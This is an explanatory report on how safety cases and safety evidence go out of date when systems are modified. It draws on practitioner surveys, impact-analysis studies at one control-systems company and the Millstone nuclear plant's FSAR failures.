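# Keeping safety cases current when systems are modified: the record of nuclear, offshore, aviation, defence and rail

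## Safety cases, modifications and how the two come apart

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. In the UK, law or government policy has required safety cases for nuclear sites, offshore oil and gas installations, railways and military equipment. According to ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the Ministry of Defence's guidance for the teams that buy and support its equipment, a few pages may be enough for a low-risk system, but a nuclear licence requires far more.

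Engineers usually write the safety case before the system first runs. Kelly and McDermid point out in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* that the argument therefore rests on predictions of how the equipment and its operators will behave, and would almost certainly need revising even if nobody modified the system. Plants, ships and aircraft also stay in service for decades, during which their owners fit new parts, give them new jobs and keep them running past their design life. A modification that makes the safety case wrong may or may not make the system dangerous, and nobody can tell which from the document alone.

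### What a safety case contains

Kelly and McDermid, who developed their method at the University of York with funding from the engine maker Rolls-Royce, divide a safety case into requirements, argument, evidence and context. The requirements appear in the case as claims, and the context consists largely of assumptions. An invented example shows how these fit together. A chemical plant cools a reaction vessel with river water, and a single pump moves the water. If the pump stops while the vessel is hot, the vessel may burst. The safety case for the pump might run like this:

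- Claim: the pump will deliver cooling water whenever the vessel is hot.
- Argument: the part most likely to stop the pump is its rubber seal, which fails in water that is too warm. The seal tolerates 35 °C and the water never gets that warm, so the seal will hold.
- Evidence: a report of the manufacturer's test, in which the seal ran at 35 °C for a year without leaking, and ten years of river temperature readings.
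- Assumptions: the water reaching the pump never exceeds 28 °C, and the seal in the pump is the model that the manufacturer tested.

Safety evidence is the general name for the hazard analyses, specifications, test results and recorded assumptions that an argument like this rests on. Kelly and McDermid, drawing partly on discussions with Rolls-Royce safety engineers, found that many safety cases leave their assumptions unrecorded. Everyone at the plant knows that the river is cold, so the 28 °C figure may never be written down, and an engineer who wants to know whether a change matters must first work out what was assumed.

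Some industries keep much the same content under other names. A US nuclear operator's Final Safety Analysis Report (FSAR) describes the plant and shows that it is safe. An aircraft manufacturer supports certification with system safety assessments, which analyse how each system can fail and what would happen if it did. These documents need not set out their argument as explicitly as the pump's safety case does, but they also contain claims about what equipment will do, analyses and tests to back those claims, and conditions under which the claims hold, so they can go out of date in the same ways.

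### Four kinds of mismatch

The most familiar way for a safety case to become out of date is for somebody to change the system. For example, a maintenance crew fits a seal from another supplier because the old model is out of stock, and the test report in the safety case now covers a seal that is no longer in the pump.

A system's use or surroundings can also change while its hardware stays the same. For example, a factory may open upstream and discharge warm water, or managers may decide to run the vessel through August, when it used to stand idle. Operators' behaviour can change too, as in Kelly and McDermid's example of a warning buzzer in British train cabs. The safety argument depends on the assumption that drivers heed the buzzer, but if it sounds more often than necessary, they may come to cancel it by reflex and carry on, which would make the assumption false even though nobody had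 modified the train.

Equipment also changes as it ages. Rubber hardens, and a seal that passed its test when new may leak at 30 °C after eight years. ASEMS treats ageing as a matter of what the owner knows about the equipment's condition, not just how old it is. That seems right, because a ten-year-old seal inspected last month is less of a problem for the safety argument than a three-year-old seal that nobody has looked at.

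Finally, the description may have been wrong from the start. Perhaps the manufacturer's thermometer read four degrees high, or the drawing shows a seal that the builders never fitted. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a nuclear reactor's control system that must respond within 5 seconds. Software analysis puts the worst case at 2.7 seconds. After the safety argument is accepted, the engineers learn that the analysis tool had a flaw. Tests had separately measured a worst time of 2.4 seconds, so the claim still has some support, but the analysis counts for little until someone reruns it on a corrected tool.

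A safety case is stale when it no longer describes the system as it is built, operated or used. The word fits the replaced seal better than the mistaken drawing, since a document that was never right cannot become stale. In practice the difference may be hard to see. An inspector who finds the wrong seal in the pump ten years later may have no way of knowing whether the seal was replaced or the drawing was wrong from the start. Either way, the plant's operators have lost their reason for believing that the pump is safe, even if it is.

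### Updating when something changes

Some duties to update a safety case begin when somebody changes the system or learns something new about it. ASEMS lists the events that should prompt a revision of a military safety case, including modifications and repairs that affect safety, a new role or operating environment, findings from accidents and inspections, use beyond the intended life, and the contracting out of safety management. In US nuclear power, 10 CFR 50.59 separates the plant changes that an operator may make on its own authority from those that need the regulator's approval first. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a 2026 proposal from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, would give operators more latitude.

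When a modification triggers a duty to update the safety case, the first step is change impact analysis, working out which parts of the system, the evidence and the argument the change would affect. Most safety standards call for this analysis, but de la Vara, Borg and colleagues (2016), in *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice*, found that the standards give only general guidance on how to do it. A systematic review of the research, *Safety Case Maintenance*, reached the same conclusion and described how industry updates safety cases as manual, error-prone and expensive.

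In Kelly and McDermid's method, the engineer first has to recognise that something has challenged the safety case. She marks the challenged item on a diagram of the argument and follows the lines of support to see what else is affected. Doubtful evidence threatens the claims that rest on it. A doubtful assumption can affect more of the argument, because it applies to every claim beneath the point where it is introduced. She then chooses a repair, such as a design change, fresh evidence or a more modest claim, and rebuilds the argument from the highest damaged claim downwards. The repair is itself a change, so she must check what else it affects.

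The test report covers the old seal, so once the seal is replaced, the report no longer supports the claim that the seal tolerates 35 °C. The claim that the pump keeps running depends on that tolerance, so it loses support too. The plant could test the new seal or go back to the old one. It could also commit to shutting the vessel down whenever the river passes 25 °C, but the vessel's safety would then depend on the river thermometer, which nobody had treated as safety equipment before.

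The method cautiously marks everything that a change might affect, and the engineer then removes whatever she judges unaffected. Kelly and McDermid advise her to record her reasons, since a wrong "no impact" decision can hide the consequences of a change. *Safety Case Maintenance* found other published methods similarly pessimistic. Somebody must examine each false alarm, and people who examine many may become quick to dismiss the next.

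Duties of this kind work well for changes that come with paperwork, such as a purchase order for a new seal, and they make people think before the change goes live. But they depend on somebody noticing that something needs review, and there is no paperwork to draw attention to a warming river, hardening rubber or a thermometer that has always read wrong. Whoever notices must also think the matter worth analysing, and first impressions are a poor guide. Jaradat, Graydon and Bate (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, warn that the impact of a change might not be obvious. Jaradat and Bate, in *Systematic Maintenance of Safety Cases to Reduce Risk*, add that seemingly minor changes may have a major impact because the elements of a safety case depend so heavily on one another.

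A series of small changes is even harder to catch. Suppose the plant makes four modifications over six years, each of which warms the water at the pump by 2 °C. Each time, an engineer finds a maximum of 28 °C in the safety case, adds 2, and approves the change because 30 is below the seal's limit of 35. All four sums are correct, but the water can now reach 36 °C because nobody updated the maximum in the safety case. If each engineer had done so, the fourth would have started from 34, calculated 36 and stopped.

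Kelly and McDermid recommend building margins like the seal's seven degrees into a safety argument. They compare such a margin to a crumple zone, because it absorbs a change before the change affects higher-level claims. This is good advice, but if nobody records how much of a margin has been used, several people can rely on the same margin for different changes.

### Updating by the calendar

Other duties fall due on a set date, whether or not anyone has noticed a change. UK offshore operators must thoroughly review each safety case at least every five years, and nuclear operators in many countries conduct a periodic safety review, usually every ten. The Offshore Major Accident Regulator's *The Offshore Thorough Review Process And Summaries Inspection Guide* (2019) states that an offshore review should cover the basic assumptions of the case, ageing, and changes in design and operation,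 with attention to their cumulative effect. A triggered duty tends to miss these things. A reviewer who measured the water at the pump on a hot day would find 36 °C without needing to know which modification had caused it.

The obvious weakness of a five-yearly review is the long gap between reviews. If a crew fits the wrong seal a month after one review, almost five years may pass before the next. For that reason, UK offshore operators also have a continuing duty to revise the case, and the regulator's guide warns against letting the five-yearly review replace routine monitoring. A review can also miss the error if the reviewers compare documents only with other documents, because the drawing and the parts list may both show a seal that was never fitted.

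Some scheduled updates require less than a review of the whole safety case. US nuclear operators must file updates to the final safety analysis report (FSAR) no more than 24 months apart, under the text of *Maintenance of records, making of reports* in force in July 2026, published in the online federal regulations (eCFR). Each update brings together the changes the operator has made and the analyses it has carried out, but it will not reveal a change that nobody recorded.

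The same rule allows an update lag of about 30 months. Update lag is the time between a change going live and the revision of the safety case to cover it. Each FSAR update need only include changes up to six months before the filing date, so a change that goes live just after that cut-off misses the coming update and may wait another 24 months for the one after. A newer set of US reactor rules, in the eCFR's *Updating Final Safety Analysis Reports*, keeps the 24-month maximum between updates.

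10 CFR 50.59 applies when the operator makes the change, not when it files the update, so a long lag does not mean that nobody considered safety. But for up to 30 months, an engineer who consults only the filed document may still start from 28 °C, which makes the calculation in the pump example possible.

### The evidence and its biases

No industry publishes the proportion of its safety cases that are out of date. Calculating it would mean drawing safety cases at random and comparing each with the equipment it describes. Before de la Vara and colleagues published their survey in 2016, there was little data even on the narrower question of how often engineers face the various problems of change impact analysis. The available evidence comes from surveys, inspection findings, event reports and accident inquiries, all of which are biased samples.

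Surveys cover many companies, but they depend on who answers and what they remember. De la Vara and colleagues collected 97 valid responses by advertising in LinkedIn groups and on mailing lists and by writing to people they knew. They acknowledge that the sample was not random and that volunteers may differ from the rest of the profession. They also sought only people who had been involved in change impact analysis, so companies that skip the analysis are likely to be missing, which probably makes industry practice look better than it is.

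The answers can also be hard to interpret. Of the 73 people who could say how often changes had affected their safety cases, 28.8% answered "never" or "few projects". Some may have let their safety cases go out of date, while others may have finished changing the design before they wrote the case.

Inspectors can look at the equipment itself, but they do not choose sites at random. According to the Offshore Major Accident Regulator, Britain's Health and Safety Executive inspects operators with poorer risk management more often and in greater depth, so a simple count of findings will tend to overstate the problems in an industry as a whole. The regulator also cautions in its guide that an inspection score reflects only what the inspectors examined at one point in time, so a good score proves little about the parts of an installation they did not inspect.

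Operators file event reports when something goes wrong or when they find a reportable fault. A mismatch that nobody has found produces no report, so the count depends on how hard people look. A plant that begins a careful search of its own records may seem much worse than a neighbour that has never searched.

Accident inquiries provide the most detailed evidence, because investigators can question the engineers, read successive drafts and work out when the safety case stopped matching the system. But investigators know that the system failed, and this can make an out-of-date page that would have seemed trivial before the accident look like its cause. They also seldom examine the records of similar systems that never had an accident, though those records may be just as poor.

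## What practitioners say about updating safety evidence

Engineers who keep safety evidence up to date describe the work as largely manual and hard to budget for. Much of the evidence for this comes from one international survey and a series of studies at a single maker of industrial control systems. Markus Borg, a Swedish software researcher, worked on most of them. The survey covers many industries in outline, while the company studies show in detail how developers work out what a change affects.

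### Who answered the survey

De la Vara and colleagues ran their questionnaire online from November 2013 to January 2014 and received 129 responses. They excluded 28 that gave only background information and four they judged careless. The remaining 97 respondents came from 16 industries and 28 countries, and between them had worked to 47 safety standards. Aerospace was the largest group. Most respondents had at least five years' or five projects' experience of impact analysis.

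Eighty-four people answered the questions on when they carry out impact analysis, 84 answered those on tools, and 90 answered those on the problems they met. Some chose "I don't know" for particular kinds of evidence, which left 73 answers on how often changes had affected safety cases. That question, like many of the others, used a five-step scale from "never" to "every project". A project therefore counts the same whether the team revised its safety case after every change or after only one of many.

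The respondents' experience also came mostly from systems that had yet to enter service. About half (51%) had analysed changes to a new system during its development in most or all of their projects. Only 23% had analysed changes during maintenance that often, and 54% had done so in few projects or none. They therefore had the least experience of systems in service, whose safety cases have decades in which to go out of date.

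### Tools, links and effort

The survey asked how much software helped people trace the effects of a change. The lowest level on the scale was fully manual work, such as reading documents and asking colleagues. For changes that start in a safety case, 56.1% of respondents chose this level, compared with 68.1% for changes to assumptions and operating conditions and 31.5% for changes to source code. Only one respondent in 72 reported a high degree of automation for assumptions.

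It makes sense that assumptions come last, because software can easily find every test report that mentions a seal's part number but cannot find every claim that depends on a cold river if nobody recorded the river's temperature. De la Vara and colleagues single this out as a concern because poor management of changed assumptions led to the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996.

An earlier survey of 52 practitioners, by Nair and others, also suggested that people manage changes to safety evidence mainly by hand. It adds less support than an independent survey would, because De la Vara worked on both surveys and his team invited participants from the first to take part in the second. Some of the same people may have given the same answer twice.

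Half of the 90 people who answered the questions on problems said they lacked adequate tools in most or all of their projects. Nearly as many (47%) had trouble that often estimating how much effort a change would take, and only four had never had that trouble. A third often found it difficult to determine how a change would affect the system's safety. The difficulty of estimating effort may matter more than it seems, because a manager who cannot predict how much work an update will take will struggle to schedule it before a release.

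Respondents also complained about traceability, the recorded links that connect a requirement to the design, code and tests that depend on it. In most or all of their projects, 37% found too few links, 38% found links too coarse to show what a change would affect, and 16% found links so detailed that maintaining them took more work than the analysis required.

The survey gives only limited support for better tools as a remedy. De la Vara and colleagues compared how much automation people had with how often they complained about tools. The correlation averaged −0.15 across the different kinds of evidence, on a scale from −1 to 1 where zero means no relationship, so people with more automation complained only slightly less. Companies with the hardest work may also buy the most tools, which would hide some of the benefit.

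When the researchers asked an open question about how to improve impact analysis, 51 of the 76 people who answered wanted better information, such as guidance, training and clearer links. Thirty-five mentioned the process and 27 mentioned tools. In free-text answers, individual respondents also described deadline pressure, shortages of competent staff, and the different interests of suppliers, customers and lawyers, all problems that software will do little to solve.

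### Whether safety cases change when their evidence does

De la Vara and colleagues suspect that many companies do not update their safety cases when the underlying evidence changes. Their first reason is that respondents reported changes to safety cases less often than the researchers expected. For six other kinds of evidence, including requirements and source code, the median answer was that changes led to an impact analysis in "most projects". For safety cases, the median answer was that changes had affected them in only "some projects", even though a safety case refers to all these other items.

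Their second reason is that safety cases had no strong correlation with anything that sets off an analysis. For each pair of items, they checked whether people who often analysed changes starting from the first also often saw changes affect the second, and they counted a correlation above 0.59 as strong.

The researchers offer two explanations in which no one has neglected an update. First, the changes may not matter to the argument. For example, a new supplier's address on the seal's test report does not affect the claim about the pump. Second, teams may write the safety case only after the design has settled. Writing it so late has its own risk because, as the researchers point out, people may then look only for evidence that the finished design is safe.

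Their own tables can be used to test the suspicion. The percentages below cover seven of the 14 kinds of evidence in the survey and are calculated from the number of people who gave each answer.

| Kind of evidence | Changes affected it in few projects or none | Changes affected it in most or all projects | Impact analysis from it is fully manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | 18% | 49% | 32% |
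| Test specifications | 19% | 49% | 39% |
| Results of manual reviews and inspections | 23% | 51% | 56% |
| Requirements | 24% | 45% | 40% |
| Safety analysis results | 27% | 42% | 41% |
| Safety cases | 29% | 48% | 56% |
| Assumptions and operating conditions | 44% | 30% | 68% |

Respondents reported changing safety cases about as often as most other kinds of evidence. The median answer was "some projects" for safety cases and for eight of the other 13 kinds, including source code. Respondents reported frequent changes to safety cases slightly more often than to requirements or safety analyses. The gap between the medians is probably not a sign of neglect, since the same reasoning would suggest that programmers neglect to change their code. A more likely reason is that many analyses end with the conclusion that nothing else needs to change. The median for safety cases is also fragile, since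 it would have been "most projects" if two of the 73 respondents had answered one step higher.

The missing correlation is better evidence, because safety cases were the only one of the 14 kinds with no strong correlations. But four other kinds had only one each, including test specifications, which engineers would normally revise when requirements or code change. The researchers also listed only correlations above their threshold, so those for safety cases may have fallen just short of it.

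Another of their comparisons, however, suggests that safety cases do follow their evidence. People who often saw changes affect their safety analyses also tended to see changes affect their safety cases, with a correlation of 0.74, one of the three highest in that set. This is not proof, because people on unsettled projects may report frequent changes to everything.

The survey therefore gives little support to the suspicion, though it does not refute it. De la Vara and colleagues first raise it cautiously, writing that practitioners "might not" be managing the changes adequately. But they conclude that management of safety case changes often seems to be inadequate, which is a stronger claim than their numbers support.

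Only 21 people (28.8%) answered "never" or "few projects", and the figure does not measure how many safety cases are out of date. A change can "affect" a safety case that nobody then revises, so a respondent with a badly outdated safety case could truthfully have answered "every project", and one whose safety cases were all accurate could have answered "never". A random sample of 73 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, but these respondents were volunteers, so no margin can be calculated.

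Volunteers' answers can still show that a difficulty exists and that it is not limited to one industry or standard. The answers about manual work and effort are useful for this because they concern work the respondents did themselves. However, respondents may not know whether a safety case still matches its system.

### Experience and the frequency of problems

De la Vara and colleagues found that more experienced practitioners reported meeting these problems only slightly less often. The correlations between experience and how often people met each problem ranged from −0.32 to −0.10, with an average of −0.19. The researchers conclude that newcomers meet the difficulties at once and that experience rarely removes them.

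That may be right, but we would expect weak correlations even if experience did help. Companies tend to give their hardest changes to their most experienced engineers. Experienced engineers may also notice missing links that a newcomer would overlook, and so report more trouble while doing better work. Most respondents were fairly senior, so comparing them gives only weak evidence about how novices differ from experts.

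The survey also recorded how often problems arose, not how long people took to deal with them. In interviews at the control-systems company, developers said that experienced colleagues complete an impact analysis faster. Both findings could be true if experienced developers face the same disorganised documents as newcomers but know which ones to open.

### Nine years of impact analyses at one company

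The company's two main development sites are in Sweden and India. Its software dates from the 1980s and has more than a million lines of code. Before committing a change to the code, a developer must fill in an impact analysis form with about a dozen questions, such as which documents to revise and which tests to run. At the end of development, the company presents a safety case to an external assessor. The completed forms are a crucial part of that case, so a careless form directly weakens it.

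Borg, Gotel and Wnuk (2013), in *Enabling Traceability Reuse for Impact Analyses*, extracted these forms from the company's issue tracker, the database in which its staff record faults and other problems. Of 26,120 issues from 2000 to 2012, 4,845 had a completed form, covering nine years of development. The rest had none, for reasons that included duplicate reports, faults that nobody could reproduce and postponed changes. De la Vara and colleagues later reported more than 10,000 forms for this study, which does not match the original paper.

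In 1,814 of the forms (37.4%), the researchers found no link to any requirement, test, manual or other item outside the code. One engineer said such forms often state that the change concerns details too fine for any document to cover. That may be true of many of them, but a developer who had overlooked an affected document could have written the same thing. The researchers' software also recognised only correctly formatted document numbers, so it would have missed links typed informally.

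The forms that did contain links show why the question is hard to answer. The researchers mapped forms and documents as a network, linking each form to every item it named, and found that 65% of them belonged to one connected group with no clear clusters. They take this as a sign that long evolution had left the system deeply intertwined. A developer could not safely assume that a change would affect only one part of it.

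Official trace links were of limited help. The company maintained them only for safety-classified parts of the software, and only in one direction, from requirements through design and code to tests. A developer who started from a fault in the code had to search old forms, look through documents or ask a more experienced colleague.

More trace links might not have changed every engineer's habits. *Software Engineers' Information Seeking Behavior in Change Impact Analysis* (Borg, Alégroth and Runeson, 2017) drew on interviews with 14 engineers at the company and found that some did not consider the links particularly useful for impact analysis. The engineers tended to prefer support that let them search, browse or ask as they saw fit. Safety standards require companies to maintain trace links, so a company may pay for links that its developers don't use because they ask colleagues instead.

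### How long an analysis takes

The best available figures for effort come from the same 14 interviews. In *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software*, Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk (2016) estimate that a developer at the company spends 50 to 100 hours a year on impact analysis. The estimate assumes about one analysis a week, each taking one to two hours.

The individual answers covered a much wider range than that. Two people said an average analysis took less than an hour, three said one to two hours, four said four to six hours and three said one to two days. Seven of these twelve estimates are at least twice the upper figure in the researchers' calculation. At four to six hours a week, the total would be 200 to 300 hours a year.

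The weekly rate may be too high. One senior engineer thought a typical developer analysed about 20 bug corrections a year, which at four to six hours each comes to 80 to 120 hours. The archive of forms also suggests a lower rate. It contains about 540 forms for each year of development, enough for only about 11 developers to complete one a week, although the projects involved hundreds of engineers. Some of those engineers did not write code, and the rate may have risen since those forms were completed. Still, 50 to 100 hours a year per developer seems a reasonable guess for this one company, with a wide margin of error.

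Borg and colleagues tried to measure how long an analysis takes by recording the time between a developer receiving an issue and first submitting the form. They showed the results to the interviewees, none of whom thought they reflected the time an analysis takes, because developers work on several things at once and leave low-priority issues waiting. The researchers also counted how often developers revised a form, as a sign of difficulty, but some revisions only corrected typing errors.

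The extra work created by safety paperwork is even harder to isolate because developers must understand a fault before they can fix it, and much of that effort is also impact analysis. One senior developer said that the exploration would take almost as long without the formal analysis. If so, abolishing the forms would save a company much less time than the total hours spent on impact analysis.

Early in a project, the company covers a package of new development with one comprehensive analysis. Once the code is complete and formal verification begins, developers analyse each correction separately. The effort therefore depends on how a company groups its changes as well as on how many it makes. A company that released corrections continuously would have fewer chances to group them, but the interviews do not show how much effort that would take.

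### What happens to the forms

The general difficulty interviewees mentioned most often was motivation. Senior engineers struggled to convince others that the analyses were worthwhile, and junior engineers had trouble believing it themselves. One interviewee had seen newcomers fill in answers just to move an issue through the process. Another doubted his own answers and had no way to check them because, he said, "I am the judge."

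Thiborg-Ericson's (2014) master's thesis, *Filling In Safety Impact Analysis Forms*, describes how such doubts and shortcuts affect the paperwork. It draws on interviews with developers, reviewers and managers at an unnamed maker of industrial control software. This may be the same company, since it also developed in Sweden and India and used a 13-question form.

Some developers there kept old forms and edited them for each new fault. This saved time, because developers who always work on the same part of the software give many of the same answers, but it also spread mistakes. One sub-question was easy to miss on the page, and Thiborg-Ericson thinks copying is the most likely reason so many forms left it blank. Developers who start from a completed form also have less reason to think through each question again.

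Thiborg-Ericson took the answers to the first question on 57 forms, whether the problem was safety-critical, and showed them to a member of the board that approved changes. The board member judged 13 of the answers insufficient and was unsure about five more. This was one man's opinion, and he saw each answer without the rest of the form, but he normally helped decide whether a change could go ahead.

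A rule meant to improve the evidence discouraged developers from adding tests to the permanent set. Colleagues had to rerun each added test whenever they changed the part of the software it covered, so each new test slowed later repairs. Some developers described a test in one answer to show that their repair worked, then left it off the list of new documents to keep it out of the permanent set, which meant that nobody would repeat it after the next change.

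The approval board read only a few of the answers, and nobody reviewed the complete forms until the end of the project, when the developers might have forgotten the details. Some developers had also written the code before the board approved the change, so the analysis could no longer influence the decision to start work, though it could still reveal a problem before release. Reviewers used to attend the board's meetings and see the forms early, and staff at the company had suggested returning to that arrangement.

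The company had asked for a software tool to improve the forms. Thiborg-Ericson advised against one because he thought it would solve only one of the severe problems. He recommended earlier reviews, a clear policy on balancing safety and efficiency, and a way for developers to criticise the process anonymously. He also wanted to drop the question about how each fault could have been avoided, or make it optional. Some developers had answered it with jokes, and the team that ran the process said it had used the answers to that question and a related one only once.

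### A tool that recommends what to check

*Supporting Change Impact Analysis Using a Recommendation System* (Borg, Wnuk and colleagues, 2016) describes ImpRec, a tool that Borg and others built at the control-systems company. ImpRec takes a new issue report, looks for similar past reports and suggests documents that the change may affect. It concentrates on items other than code, which the interviewees had found harder to trace than code.

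The researchers first replayed 12 years of the company's issue reports to see what ImpRec would have suggested. Its top ten recommendations included about 40% of the items that a change actually affected. They then gave the tool to two development teams on different continents. Records of its use suggested that it could support the work, and developers said in interviews that they found it valuable.

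A list that contains 40% of the right answers can save a developer some searching, but a developer who relied on the list alone would miss more than half of what the change affects. The test may also overstate the tool's accuracy. A replay of old reports presumably has to treat developers' records as correct, so ImpRec would not be penalised for missing a document that the developers also missed. A tool that learns from past analyses is also likely to do worst with a new kind of change, for which there are no similar reports.

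Before the trial, Borg and colleagues warned that such a tool might give engineers a false sense of security and make them less likely to look beyond its suggestions. But the tool should be compared with how people already work. In *Findability through Traceability* (2012), Borg argued that several risks of automating impact analysis were already present in the manual process. Developers who copy old forms also rely on past answers, and they have no ranked list of alternatives to prompt them to look further.

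## Millstone and the design basis of US nuclear plants

Surveys and impact analysis forms show how engineers update safety evidence, but rarely whether the evidence still matches the equipment. US nuclear inspectors began checking this widely in 1996, after it emerged that the Millstone plant in Connecticut had for years refuelled one of its reactors in a way that its Final Safety Analysis Report (FSAR) did not allow for. The inspectors found mismatches at most other plants too, though a later study suggested that many such problems had existed since the plants were built.

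### The FSAR and the rule on changes

A company applying for a licence to operate a US reactor must submit a final safety analysis report (FSAR) to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the NRC's *Request for Information Pursuant to 10 CFR 50.54(f)* (1996), the FSAR is the main basis for the decision to grant the licence, and inspectors later use it to check how the company runs the plant. It contains the plant's design basis, meaning the functions that equipment must perform and the limits within which it must perform them. For example, a cooling system might have to remove heat from a pool of used fuel and keep the water below 150 °F (66 °C).

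FSARs differ greatly in detail. Turkey Point's in Florida ran to five volumes and Palo Verde's in Arizona to 31, according to figures the NRC (1996) sent to Congressman Sam Gejdenson. The periodic updates need only match the original's level of detail. Most plant changes concern details that the FSAR never described, so they leave little or no trace in it. Thompson (1997), in *Millstone Lessons Learned Report, Part 2*, an NRC staff paper, adds that neither the regulator nor the industry had consistently applied the update rule to design-basis information that arose from later regulations and safety issues. Some of that information existed only in other files.

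10 CFR 50.59, the rule that lets operators make some changes without prior approval, dates from 1962. It covers changes to equipment or procedures described in the final safety analysis report (FSAR), and tests not described there. In 1996, the operator needed approval if a change altered the technical specifications, which are the operating limits attached to the licence, or raised an "unreviewed safety question". The NRC dropped that phrase in 1999 and rewrote the criteria behind it.

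| Subject of the test | In 1996, the operator needed approval if the change... | Under the 1999 revision, the operator needs approval if the change... |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents the FSAR already analyses | might increase their probability or consequences | increases their frequency or consequences more than minimally |
| Malfunctions the FSAR already analyses | might increase their probability or consequences | increases their likelihood or consequences more than minimally |
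| New kinds of event | might create an accident or malfunction of a different type | creates the possibility of an accident of a different type, or a malfunction with a different result |
| Safety limits | reduces a safety margin defined in the basis for a technical specification | exceeds or alters a design-basis limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material |
| Methods of analysis | (no separate test) | departs from a method that the FSAR describes for its safety analyses or design basis |

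Read literally, the 1996 wording of 50.59 required approval for any possible increase in the chance of an accident, however small. Most operators followed 1988 industry guidance, which NRC staff had never endorsed because they considered it inconsistent with the rule. The two sides had therefore worked with the rule for years without agreeing on what it required.

The revised rule also requires operators to treat the FSAR as if it already included the changes they have evaluated since the last filed update. In the river-cooled pump example, the fourth engineer would have to start from 34 °C, even if the filed document still listed 28 °C. Small increases in risk can still accumulate, because each increase need only be minimal relative to the level left by the previous change. The test for malfunctions with a different result later proved especially hard to apply to software.

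Operators use the rule often. Palo Verde reported 255 evaluations under 50.59 in 12 months and Wolf Creek in Kansas reported 172, while Fort Calhoun in Nebraska, which had a much shorter FSAR than either, reported 26 in 18 months. One NRC inspection procedure suggested that inspectors review 5% of these evaluations. Nobody routinely analysed the combined effect of all the changes. In December 1995 NRC staff nevertheless told their chairman that they had "reasonable assurance" that safety margins had not eroded. One of their main reasons was that operators understood their own design bases, but within a year the NRC was asking operators to prove that they did.

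### Early unloading at Unit 1

The Northeast Nuclear Energy Company ran Millstone's three reactors. During a refuelling outage, crews move fuel from the reactor to a pool of water. The fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor stops, but less as time passes, so the pool has less heat to remove if crews wait longer before moving the fuel.

The FSAR for Unit 1 described two cases. In the normal case, crews moved part of the core after 150 hours, and the pool's own cooling system could remove the heat. In the emergency case, they moved the whole core after 250 hours, and the pool also needed the shutdown cooling system, which normally serves the reactor.

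In practice the crews rarely waited that long. According to the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Exercise of Enforcement Discretion* (1999), they began moving the whole core before 250 hours had passed in ten refuelling outages between 1974 and 1991, and before 150 hours in seven of those. They used the shutdown cooling system to help cool the pool, but from 1980 to 1991 they had no written procedure for running the two systems together. The company also never carried out the safety evaluations that 50.59 required when it departed from the FSAR.

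Millstone's operator had a good opportunity in 1988 to notice that crews were moving spent fuel to the pool sooner than the FSAR assumed. It asked the NRC that year for permission to store more fuel in the pool, and its engineers calculated whether the cooling would be sufficient if crews waited 150 or 250 hours before moving the fuel. Nobody who prepared or reviewed the request asked whether crews actually waited that long. The new calculation agreed with the FSAR, but neither matched how the plant was operated.

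The NRC found that the early unloading had no actual safety consequences. The heat never exceeded the combined capacity of the two cooling systems, and the water temperature never passed its design limit. In most of these outages, however, the heat exceeded the design capacity of the pool's own heat exchangers, so the pool depended on a second system that crews were running without written instructions.

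The NRC did not penalise the company for routinely unloading the whole core, although the FSAR described this as an "abnormal" or "emergency" case. It could not establish that those words committed the company to doing so only rarely, and it encouraged operators to unload the whole core because this reduced other risks during a shutdown. The company's violation was to start unloading before the specified waiting time had passed. The NRC could enforce that limit because it was stated in hours, whereas the word "emergency" was open to interpretation.

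### How the practice came to light

The question first came up in June 1992, but the company did not report the problem until October 1993, after a contractor had analysed it. Its report described a hypothetical unloading after 150 hours and left out the dates of the seven outages in which crews had started unloading sooner. The NRC recorded a violation in 1994 without formally citing the company for it. It later concluded that it would have acted more firmly if it had known how often crews had unloaded early.

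The matter was reopened after George Galatis, an engineer at the company, made allegations about Unit 1 and the NRC received a petition in August 1995 to shut the reactor down. The NRC's Inspector General investigated and found, among other things, that NRC staff were unfamiliar with the parts of the FSAR on refuelling. In December the NRC required the company to explain under oath how it would keep Unit 1 in compliance with its licence and its FSAR.

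The company set up a team to find out why the FSAR was inaccurate. Thompson summarises its conclusions:

- The FSAR contained errors and omissions.
- The company's procedure for maintaining the FSAR would not have kept it accurate, even if staff had followed it precisely.
- Staff did not fully understand how the licensing documents and the design documents related to each other.

The finding about the procedure is the most useful, because it means stricter discipline alone would not have solved the problem. In a notice to other operators, the NRC (1996) passed on the team's warning that the same weaknesses might exist at Millstone's other two reactors and at Haddam Neck, a related plant in Connecticut.

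### Shutdown, verification and restart

Unit 1 was already shut for refuelling. On 20 February 1996 the company shut Unit 2 because debris could have clogged valves in an emergency cooling system after an accident. Unit 3 shut down that spring.

Inspectors found some faults that dated from the original installation and others that came from modifications. *Minutes of CRGR Meeting Number 290* (Jordan, 1996), the record of an NRC review committee, gives an example of the first kind. Workers had installed instruments with their plastic shipping plugs still in place, although the supplier's instructions were to replace them with steel ones. An example of the second kind was in the pool at Unit 1, where the company had fitted new fuel racks in 1978 and 1988. The design called for small holes in the return piping to stop water from siphoning out of the pool, but the work instructions omitted them.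 The company discovered the omission in August 1995.

In August 1996 the NRC ordered an independent check of the company's corrective work at all three units. In October it ordered the company to produce a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and to have an outside organisation oversee it. The NRC had already fined the company three times since 1993 for discriminating against employees who raised concerns. Safety documents are unlikely to stay accurate if employees expect to be punished for reporting errors in them.

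The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1997) set the fine for the wider failings at $2.1 million. Of this, $1 million was for not properly correcting problems, many of which the company's staff had already identified. Another $500,000 was for engineering failures, including design changes made without adequate safety evaluations and modifications never recorded in the FSAR. The rest was for breaches of the technical specifications and quality assurance failures. The NRC again found no actual consequences for public health.

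The NRC did not fine the company separately for the early unloading. The legal time limit had passed for most of the violations, and the NRC said it would have waived a fine anyway. By then the company had been fined for related failings, had replaced most of its management and had kept all three reactors shut for about two years.

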